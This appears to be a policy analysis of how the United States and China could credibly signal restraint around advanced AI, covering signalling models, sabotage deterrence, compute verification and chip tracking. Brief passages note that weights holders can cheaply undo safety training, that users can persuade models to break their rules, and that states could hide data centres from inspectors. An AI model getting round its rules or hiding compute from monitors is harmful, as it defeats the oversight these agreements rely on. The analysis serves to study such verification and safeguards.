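Suppose the leading state tries to prevent an attack by paying a sunk cost. A security-seeking state would pay up to 10, because it would lose that much in a war. An expansionist state would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain 100 from domination. The expansionist state would therefore make any payment that a security-seeking state would, so the payment wouldn't show which type it is. Raising the payment to 50 doesn't help, because the security-seeking state would rather fight, while the expansionist one would still pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

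Tying hands works differently because the penalty applies only if the state exploits its advantage. If an expansionist state gains 100 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 ahead, so the rival has no reason to feel safer. If the penalty is 100 or more, even an expansionist state will hold back.

The expansionist state will still make the promise in that case. Refusing would bring an attack that lowers its payoff by 10, while making and keeping the promise would not lower its payoff at all. Both types therefore promise restraint and keep their word. A rival that thought the leading state was 60 percent likely to be expansionist will still think so afterwards, but the penalty keeps the rival safe. The same condition applies to reducible costs, such as assets in escrow.

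The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the gain from domination, which the rival can't observe. If the rival suspects that the leading state values domination at 1,000, a penalty of 100 won't reassure it. Patell and Guest accept that the necessary penalty may be far larger than ordinary audience costs.

The model also assumes that the rival will attack a state that sends no signal. When both types of state are expected to send one, the rival never sees a refusal, so the modeler has to assume how the rival would interpret it. A real government might refuse for peaceful reasons, and if the rival took that refusal as proof of aggression, two security-seeking states could end up at war.

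### The special case in which the types separate

In one version of the model, tying hands does reveal whether a state is expansionist or security-seeking. A state that doesn't use its advantage may lose it, because its rival could build its own advanced AI and catch up. Suppose this prospect lowers an expansionist state's payoff by 20 but doesn't affect a security-seeking state's payoff, and the penalty for exploitation is 115.

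| Choice | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to promise, and the rival attacks | −10 | −10 |
| Promises and keeps its word | 0 | −20 |
| Promises and breaks its word | −115 | −15 |

The promise identifies which type a state is, because the security-seeking state does best by making and keeping it, while the expansionist state does best by refusing it and fighting at once. In general, this requires the penalty to be at least as large as the gain from domination plus the cost of war, which is 110 here. The expansionist state must also consider leaving an advantage unused at least as bad as a war.

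The second condition is hard to believe because an expansionist state would have to prefer an immediate and possibly nuclear war with a major power to holding the strongest position in the world for as long as it lasted. It would also have to ignore intermediate options, such as using its lead to slow the rival without conquering it.

Another problem is that the test separates states by how much they fear being overtaken, which a security-seeking state can fear too. If an unused advantage also meant a loss of 20 for the security-seeking state, it would refuse the promise and accept a war, and the rival would mistake its fear for aggression.

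### When a state's aims change after it promises

Patell and Guest model a type shift as a chance that a security-seeking state becomes expansionist before it gains its advantage. With the numbers above, the rival attacks if that chance exceeds 10 percent, even if the rival is certain of the state's present aims. If the risk is 3 percent a year, it reaches about 9 percent over three years and more than 11 percent over four. A rival that expected the state to gain its advantage in four years would then attack a government it knew to be peaceful.

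Patell and Guest argue that a state's shift from one type to the other can undermine the promise that both types make. But under the model's payoffs, a penalty large enough to leave an expansionist state with no gain from exploitation should also deter a government that turns expansionist later. The promise fails only if that government values domination more than the penalty allowed for, or finds a way to escape the penalty.

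The special case is more fragile. If a security-seeking state makes the promise sincerely and its government then turns expansionist, it will break the promise, because breaking it yields −15 and keeping it yields −20 (second table). A promise can therefore fail to restrain a state later even if it perfectly reveals the state's aims at the time. A promise can also keep the rival safe without revealing anything about those aims.

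One response to changing aims is to involve more people in decisions to use force. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say, so that a president's change of mind would not be enough to start an attack. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end much sooner. Covert operations are another gap, because a president can limit notice of them to a small group of congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

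Patell and Guest also propose appointing officials with a record of restraint. Like regular diplomacy, this would help a rival judge the present government. Neither measure solves the power-shift problem, because a decisive advantage would remove the constraints that the officials and diplomats work under.

### When the advantage is uncertain

The model starts from the worst case, in which everyone knows that the leading state will gain a decisive advantage. In practice, a rival government can doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leading state will attain it, or that the leading state would abuse it. The rival's risk of being exploited is the product of the probabilities that each of these is true.

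The figures below are purely illustrative, and the rival's threshold for attacking is still 10 percent.

| | Advantage is possible | Leading state attains it | Leading state abuses it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After a reassuring signal | 50% | 50% | 35% | 8.75% |
| After a signal that also suggests the advantage is close | 50% | 75% | 35% | 13.1% |

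The signal in the second row prevents an attack, although the rival still sees about a one-in-three chance that the leading state would abuse its power. Under Bayes' rule, security-seeking states need to be only about 1.9 times as likely as expansionist ones to send such a signal. If the advantage were certain, the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse would have to fall from 50 to 10 percent, which would require a signal that security-seeking states were nine times as likely to send.

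Uncertainty about whether the leading state will gain the advantage makes imperfect penalties useful. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leading state is expansionist, and a 30 percent chance that a penalty would deter it if it is. The penalty then lowers the chance that the state would abuse the advantage to 35 percent, which is enough to prevent an attack in this example. But uncertainty doesn't make a signal credible if an expansionist state would send it as readily as a security-seeking one. Even with only a one-in-four chance of gaining the advantage, an expansionist state still has more reason than a security-seeking one to accept a sunk cost to avoid an attack.

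The third row shows how a reassurance can backfire. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes, but warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could convince rivals that such weapons are coming. In the table, the signal reduces the rival's fear of abuse but raises its estimate of the leading state's chances by enough to increase the overall risk.

A rival may also expect the lead to be temporary. If it thinks it could catch up within five years, an assurance has to hold only until then. This reduces the type-shift problem, because the leading state's aims have less time to change.

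### Doubts about the advantage itself

A rival that doubts a decisive advantage is possible needs much less reassurance about intent. If the first probability in the table were 10 percent instead of 50, the overall risk would be only 2.5 percent before any signal.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that advanced AI will end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state planning to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once could not test the plan in realistic conditions. The rival could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer networks. Fearon therefore thinks that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

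Even so, Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could provoke a preventive attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on an exercise about the race to advanced AI, gives some evidence that beliefs about the advantage of being first affect policy. What participants thought the first state to succeed would gain influenced how seriously they considered options that might help American developers but make a crisis more dangerous.

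American statements about the advantage a lead in AI would bring can easily alarm a rival. A government that wants to calm its rival has reason to play down that advantage, so the rival will discount what it says. AI companies often describe the advantage as much larger. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Beijing may find that more believable than an official denial because Anthropic knows its own technology well, although it also wants to impress investors.

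### Rising states and unclear motives

Yoder describes the power-shift problem in the more familiar setting of rising states. Good behaviour by a state that is still weak, as China was in the early 2000s, is little evidence of what it will do later. Growing power makes a state's assurances less believable but its threats more believable, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing when it is stronger.

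Yoder argues that observers usually worry less about the established power than about a rising one, because the established power has already shown what it does at the height of its strength. AI complicates this because the United States, the established power, would also be the rising one if AI greatly increased its lead. American officials could point to their country's conduct in the 1990s, when no rival came close to matching its power. Chinese officials could reply that Russia and China had nuclear weapons even then, so that record doesn't show how the United States would behave if it no longer feared retaliation.

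Yoder suggests that a declining power can sometimes test a rising one by pulling back from a region. A hostile rising power then has less reason to hide its aims and may reveal them early. The test is harder to use with AI because if Washington lifted its chip restrictions to see what Beijing would do, it would be supplying the capability it was worried about.

A rival can also misread an act because it doesn't know which issue motivated the act. Yoder calls this issue ambiguity and compares it to an equation with two unknowns, because the observer needs to know both what the other state wants on an issue and how much that issue matters to it. China's claims in the South China Sea pose this problem for Washington.

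American chip restrictions might reflect concern about Chinese weapons, a wish to protect American companies, or a plan to keep China weak in every field. The last would alarm Beijing far more than the first. Washington has an incentive to give the narrowest explanation whatever its motive, so its explanation isn't enough to show which motive is real.

Cooperation can also be ambiguous. If the two governments agreed to stop terrorists from using AI to design biological weapons, each would learn that the other feared terrorism, but very little about how it would treat a weaker rival. Kydd's idea that trust can grow from a minor issue to a major one depends on a state having similar aims across issues, which Yoder thinks is often untrue.

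Early hostility can be misleading too. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain quarrelled over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to Washington than to London. Once these were settled in Washington's favour, the two countries' aims turned out to be largely compatible. Yoder thinks China might similarly become easier to cooperate with after its disputes in East Asia are settled, if its wider aims are compatible with American ones. But settling those disputes could take decades, and governments would have to judge each other's plans for AI long before then.

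### Sabotage in place of trust

Some writers conclude that assurances cannot reassure rivals at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state should expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's AI project threatens a state's survival if it succeeds, because the rival could then dominate that state, and also if the rival loses control of the system, so no major power would wait for either result.

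In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write, "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". They use ASI, or artificial superintelligence, to mean AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that such a system was for peaceful purposes.

The proposal tries to make deterrence orderly by setting out steps of increasing severity. A state would begin by spying on a suspicious project. It could then secretly corrupt the project's training, openly attack its computers or power supply, and in an extreme case bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to understand these steps in advance, so that a limited attack doesn't start a wider war. They also want data centres built far from cities, and an understanding that neither side will try to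 make its projects invulnerable.

The main trigger would be an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years to respond after a recursion begins. They also argue that the trigger need not be exact, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would lead it to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

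MAIM is meant to change a state's incentives so that its aims matter less. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering whether a state could deliberately build it by demonstrating restraint. The threat of sabotage, like any other pressure, also works only if the target believes complying will end it. MAIM therefore still requires believable assurances, although a promise to leave a permitted data centre alone is easier to test than a promise about how a state will use overwhelming power.

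Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage is much of a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja report Rehman and colleagues' objection that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 and there is a 70 percent chance of sabotage. If the project costs 20, continuing is still worth 10 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. If it costs 40, continuing is worth −10. The threat works only if the wasted investment is large enough or sabotage leads to further punishment.

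Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps going, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. They say that if the rival hardened its projects and rejected demands for transparency despite repeated warnings, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". That inference is too strong, because a state that has just suffered sabotage has a defensive reason to protect its data centres and keep foreigners out of them.

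### Restraint and resilience

The fullest reply to MAIM is Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would therefore watch the other with growing suspicion, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the nuclear analogy backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on a constant threat to attack first.

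This dispute stems from a disagreement about how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects many small advances that arrive at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most leading AI companies plan to automate their own research, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that this will have little effect. Mazarr accepts that the danger would change if a single decisive threshold appeared. A strategy that works only if progress is gradual is therefore a gamble, and so is a sabotage strategy that needs reliable intelligence about a sudden breakthrough.

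Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and support these commitments with transparency and restraint in using new capabilities. Mazarr doesn't expect the promises to be enough by themselves. Both countries would also keep up in AI research, gather better intelligence and, above all, make their AI systems, infrastructure and societies harder to disable.

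Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They see particular danger in the belief that the first state to build advanced AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

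Resilience could prevent a war without making either side more trusting. The earlier example assumed that an attack is certain to work, so the rival attacks when the risk of exploitation is above 10 percent. If the leading state protected its projects well enough that an attack had only an even chance of stopping them, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If the rival's own defences also halved the damage it would suffer from exploitation, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. A rival that saw a 12.5 percent risk would then have no reason to attack, even without reassurance.

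A third approach would make the United States less alarmed by China's progress. *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, recommends a foreign policy of "restraint", meaning fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten the security of the United States itself. This would give Washington less reason to attack a Chinese project. But Beijing still wouldn't know how Washington would use a lead of its own, and the large American investment in computing that CSIS recommends could make Beijing more worried about that.

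Resilience to sabotage is harder to introduce than to maintain. Burying a large data centre would take several times as long as building an ordinary one, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. A rival that expects to lose its chance to attack has a reason to act before the work is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their projects, while Mazarr wants them to hide, disperse and harden theirs. Beijing could reasonably see such an American construction site as either protection against sabotage or preparation for domination. The danger would be smaller if both countries strengthened their defences at a similar pace and began before either believed the other was close to a decisive lead.

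## What a joint AI security framework would need in order to be believed

Beijing could judge the purpose of a fortified American data centre more easily if it could check what the computers inside were doing. The rest of a joint security framework also depends on this kind of checking. A limit on training AI models means little if neither side can observe training, and penalties can't deter violations that nobody detects.

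### Checking declared computing

Under most proposals, each government would declare its large data centres and say what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, divides the checking into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work matches the state's description and follows the rules. They must also confirm that the state isn't doing undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

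The first task is hard because no state will hand its most valuable models to a rival's inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this that works rather like a sealed envelope:

1. While a data centre trains a model, equipment there computes a short code from the data, the software and the model. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them.
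2. The state later takes the real files to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Software that both sides have examined confirms that the files match the code, tests whether the work followed the rules, and reports only the result.

The codes could come from security features that leading AI chips already have, or from separate devices attached to the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the second option. A verifier records a code for all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If the state can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, the verifier can be satisfied that the data centre did nothing else. An expansionist state would then lose the easiest way to cheat, which is to run a secret military project on computers that everyone already knows about.

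Separate devices have a political advantage over new features inside chips. An advanced chip is so complex that neither government could be sure it had no hidden functions, and the techniques that might reveal its whole structure would destroy the chip. A simple recording device can come from an older factory that both sides inspect. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to build and install, while new chip features would take several years to spread. They judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

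Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to catch a violation. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a given violation, any three together would expose it 78 percent of the time, and all six 95 percent. The state in the earlier example that valued domination at 1,000 would comply only if the chance of detection were above about 82 percent, so the three human sources alone would not quite be enough, but all six would.

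The human sources are available soonest, but they are probably less independent than this calculation assumes. A government that chooses loyal staff and watches them closely weakens all three at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often do without the missing technology. But a state worried about its secrets will resist giving inspectors that access.

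Some Chinese researchers also favour technical proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, look for ways to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each side could check. Neither work commits a government to anything, but both make it harder to dismiss verification as a purely American idea.

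### Ruling out hidden sites

If inspections at declared sites were good, a state that wanted to cheat would have to do it somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that finding hidden computers is the part of verification most likely to fail.

Size matters most in whether a data centre can be detected. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and with 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

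Those results come from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately hid it. Sales records set a looser limit on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

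Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the limit it would be breaking. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap the computation used to train one model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site would reach the caps in these times:

| Cap on training one model | Hidden site with 10,000 chips | Hidden site with 100,000 chips |
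|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

A loose cap is therefore much easier to enforce than a strict one. But better algorithms let developers build the same capability with less computing power, so a cap has to fall over time to keep restricting that capability. In the strictest of these proposals, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances in AI. Their plan would require monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

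The search for hidden chips gets easier if the parties track new ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. But China is trying to build a separate supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. A state that opened its factories and helped trace its old chips would give up its best opportunities to cheat, which would be good evidence of peaceful intent.

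A large data center would be hard to hide under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 chips there. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Ships laying the cables would also be visible. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely hide a site underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building.

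Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report secret data centres or false claims about AI. Rewards would work best against large sites, because small sites employ fewer people who might talk.

### Limits in chips and rules for models

Governments could also build limits into the chips. One proposal would attach to each chip a secure unit that allowed only permitted uses. The unit might cap the speed of connections between chips, which would make very large training runs impractical, or stop a chip from working unless it received a fresh licence. An expansionist state that signed an agreement could not later switch its data centres to forbidden work overnight, because it would first have to remove or defeat the units, and inspectors might notice.

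Patell and Guest report that this technology might take several years to develop. It would also not cover older chips, or gaming processors that are nearly as capable. A bigger political obstacle is who would control the limits. If Washington could switch off chips in Chinese data centres, Beijing would see the safeguard as a weapon. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

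Rules for a model's behaviour are much easier to adopt. AI companies publish such rules in documents often called model specifications or constitutions, and train their models to follow them. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these rules. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A model trained on the new rule would refuse to help plan an attack that violated another country's sovereignty.

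Beijing could read the rule and test it on the public version of a model, but could not tell whether the Pentagon used the same version. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo this kind of training, and users can sometimes persuade a model to break its rules. An expansionist government would therefore lose almost nothing by publishing the rule. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening it with a public process for any change, limits on who may use unrestricted versions, and audits whenever someone removes the rule. If a government then dropped the rule openly, its rivals would at least get a warning.

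### Why a promise about one model is not enough

A perfect guarantee about today's model would give little assurance about its successor. AI systems already help to build newer ones, so a model that refused to plan an attack might still help to create one that would agree to. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Even a small failure rate would undermine this requirement. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations.

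A guarantee that no later generation could remove would also be dangerous, because it would partly take away the ability developers need to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also preserve a badly chosen or malicious rule indefinitely.

General research ability leaves an even wider gap, because a weapon invented with AI may not need AI to work. A model that refused every request to design a weapon could still improve sensors, materials and navigation software that human engineers could combine into one. Blocking all research with military uses would block much of the research that makes advanced AI valuable, which neither government is likely to accept.

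A framework therefore has to cover not just the behaviour of models but also the chips that train future models and the weapons that might result from their research. Chips are easier to check than weapons.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

A state could make its promise more believable by putting something valuable where others could take it away. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. The state would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the state attacked a rival. A state that deposited money instead would expect to get it back eventually and could attack as soon as it did, whereas the chips could stay abroad indefinitely.

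Outsiders could check the deposit fairly easily by counting the chips and comparing them with the state's declared total. They would find it harder to judge whether losing the chips would be a large enough penalty, since it has to match what an expansionist state would gain from domination. Chips might hold their deterrent value better than money if AI made the whole economy richer, because the state would depend on them more. But chips become outdated within a few years, and a state preparing to attack could build replacements at home. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as another possible deposit, since AI can't make those more abundant.

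The state might also take its chips back by force. If the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the state would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder. The host would need to be competent, willing to act within minutes and able to resist pressure from both Washington and Beijing, and few countries fit that description.

Automatic penalties would remove the need for a host. A state could agree, for example, that the power supply to its main military data centres would shut down if sensors detected that it had struck first. The closest precedent is a diplomatic one, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

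Such a mechanism would heavily penalise an expansionist state if it worked, but a false alarm could be disastrous for an honest one. A rival that faked evidence of an attack could shut down its opponent's data centres and then attack. An emergency override would reduce that risk, but an expansionist state could use it to escape the penalty. The state could also build new systems outside the mechanism. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

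### Weapons and laws that rule out a first strike

In 1987, Drexler proposed a more direct safeguard called an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in defence. It would stay locked until it detected an attack. Nuclear states already fit locks that prevent anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation, so the engineering is not entirely new. But an active shield would have to restrain the government that owns it, not just individual officers as those locks do.

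An expansionist government would lose the ability to strike first if most of its arsenal worked this way, but it would lose very little if only a few weapons did, because it could attack with the rest. Its rival would therefore have to check the whole arsenal, confirm that nobody had removed the locks, and look for replacement weapons without locks. Harack and colleagues think verification of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of serious effort, because weapons move around and states guard their designs closely.

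The decision to unlock is another weak point. The weapon's owner has a reason to trick the AI into believing that an attack has begun, and an enemy has a reason to hide a real attack from it. Today's AI systems are vulnerable to both kinds of deception. Patell and Guest note that each government would also push for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

Simpler restrictions would be more reliable. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its location, not determine who started the war. It could still defend the state's own territory but would be much less useful for an invasion. Both sides would need to confirm that the location system could not be tampered with, but that is a narrower problem than recognising aggression.

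Legal limits on striking first are easier to adopt but easier to evade. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president who uses force without approval from Congress to report it within 48 hours and end it within 60 days. Government lawyers argued in 2011 that air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law, and in 2018 that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. In 2025 the Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme, and justified the strikes partly as the defence of another country.

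If Congress gave itself more say over first strikes, foreign governments could follow the debate over exceptions and might learn how much support a first strike would have. But they could not rely on the law to stop a strike that was launched quickly. A similar Chinese law would reassure Washington even less, because China's legislature is not independent of the Communist Party.

Rules on human control have the same weakness. In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government explained how this would work. Even perfect compliance would not rule out aggression, because a human can order a first strike.

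### Could AI make defence dominant?

Drexler argues that advanced AI will solve many of these difficulties. *Coercive Cooperation* says that AI could make defence dominant and could also make inspection tolerable through structured transparency, which means arranging inspections so that each side learns only the facts it needs.

The claim about inspection is stronger than the claim about defence because the inspection design doesn't depend on AI that nobody has built. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that would reveal whether a training run broke the rules without revealing the model, which is a form of structured transparency. They regard perfect secrecy combined with perfect proof as an ideal that real systems can only approach, and they leave several engineering questions open.

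Structured transparency, however, works best for computers that sit in one place and leave records, which makes it a poor fit for Drexler's plan. That plan would deploy large numbers of defensive weapons around the world and ask each side to confirm that the other's could not attack, the kind of rule that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. Drexler could answer that far more capable AI would make such verification possible. If so, the two governments would lack the framework's protection until such AI existed.

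The claim that defence will win is also weaker than it looks. Drexler calls it a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone from making a pandemic organism. But to be properly positioned against a secret weapon in a rival's laboratory, defensive AI would need access to the laboratory, and a state that allowed that would already have accepted very intrusive inspection. Drexler acknowledges that such powers of intervention suggest dystopian possibilities. The truism also applies to attackers, whose AI might thwart the defences.

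Even a successful defence could threaten other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile shield among possible AI superweapons because it could remove a rival's ability to strike back. Gorbachev objected to missile defence at Reykjavik for the same reason. Defences would be stabilising only if both countries had them at about the same time, or if they protected people and infrastructure without stopping nuclear retaliation. Better software security, medical countermeasures and power grids that recover quickly from attack come closer to meeting that test than a missile shield does.

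Drexler is right that AI could favour defence, and governments should fund research to test whether it will. But a framework negotiated now should work reasonably well even if AI turns out to favour attackers, which means restricting some capabilities as well as building defences.

### Sharing benefits and safety techniques

A framework is more attractive to a rival if it offers benefits as well as limits. Harack and colleagues consider several ways to share the benefits of AI, including money, chips, finished models and access to models over the internet. They conclude that sharing depends mainly on whether the recipient can show that it won't use what it receives against the provider. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency have given states this kind of assurance for civilian nuclear technology.

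How well sharing AI signals good intent depends largely on whether the giver can take back what it shared. An expansionist state might offer its rival online access to powerful AI, because the rival would come to depend on a service the giver could cut off in a crisis. Brundage notes that it is hard for a country to prove it will keep a promise of long-term access. Handing over chips is more convincing, since the giver can't easily recover them, but the recipient might use them to train military systems.

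Joint ownership avoids part of this problem. When countries pool resources in a shared institution, each can see how the others use them, and Harack and colleagues think such agreements can be verified today. Their example is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries set up in the 1950s to manage industries essential for war. A shared AI project for medicine or energy would be a modest version of this, but an expansionist state could join and keep its best chips at home. The project would therefore show little about military aims unless the members moved a large part of their computing into it.

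Sharing safety and security techniques seems less risky. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, one of Shih's co-authors, has studied transfers of nuclear safety technology. Each country is safer if locks on the other's nuclear weapons prevent a rogue officer from launching a missile, and the locks don't increase the missile's range. Similarly, the United States would benefit if Chinese developers could better prevent accidents or stop criminals from stealing dangerous models.

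Safety and strength are harder to separate in AI. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also does so for military instructions, and generals may deploy a weapon sooner if they trust it. Explaining how a safeguard works can also help a rival find weaknesses in the sharing state's systems. The safest techniques to share are probably ways of testing for dangerous behaviour, reporting accidents and controlling access, because these add little to what a model can do.

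Help with security may be better evidence of the giver's intentions than help with safety. If Washington taught Chinese companies to protect their data centres from intruders, it would make its own spying and sabotage harder. An expansionist government would be less willing to give such help because it would want to keep those options. A security-seeking government might also hesitate, since it would lose one way of watching for violations. The help would make most sense after inspections had begun to provide the information that used to come from spying.

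### From a hotline to inspected limits

No government would accept all of this at once. Brundage suggests that rivals share information tit for tat, each revealing a little more as the other responds. The sequence below starts with an incident hotline and ends with inspected limits. The last column shows how confident a rival might be, after each completed step, that the other state seeks security, starting from 20 percent. The ratios are illustrative guesses, and each compares only states that have completed the earlier steps.

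| Completed step | What an expansionist state gives up | How many times likelier a security-seeking state is to complete it | Rival's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Almost nothing | 1.1 | 22% |
| Regular exchange of accident reports and safety techniques | Some secrecy about failures | 1.3 | 26% |
| Joint test of inspection equipment | An excuse for calling verification impossible | 1.2 | 30% |
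| Checked declarations of chips and large data centres | Secrecy about the size of its programme | 2 | 46% |
| Recording devices and inspectors at declared sites | Secret military training at known sites | 2.5 | 68% |
| Inspected limits on training, with chips tracked from the factory | Most routes to a decisive lead | 3 | 87% |

The first step is already under discussion. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for it and China to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Installing a hotline reveals almost nothing about intent, since even enemies want to avoid an accidental war. Using it reveals somewhat more, because a government that reports an embarrassing failure of its own before its rival finds out accepts a small disadvantage it could have avoided.

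The second step extends this from emergencies to routine reporting. Each side could check the other's reports against its own intelligence. Consistently accurate reports would show that the other government could keep a minor promise, and omissions would be a warning before anything important depended on its honesty.

The third step has a good precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists tested at each other's nuclear sites whether they could measure underground explosions. An AI version might put recording devices designed by engineers from both sides in an ordinary commercial data centre in each country. The two governments could invite each other's experts to try to defeat the equipment. IFP, an American research organisation, has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and such a test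 would be a natural place to start. It would make the later steps possible and make it harder for either side to claim that inspections can't work, though it would reveal little about either state's aims.

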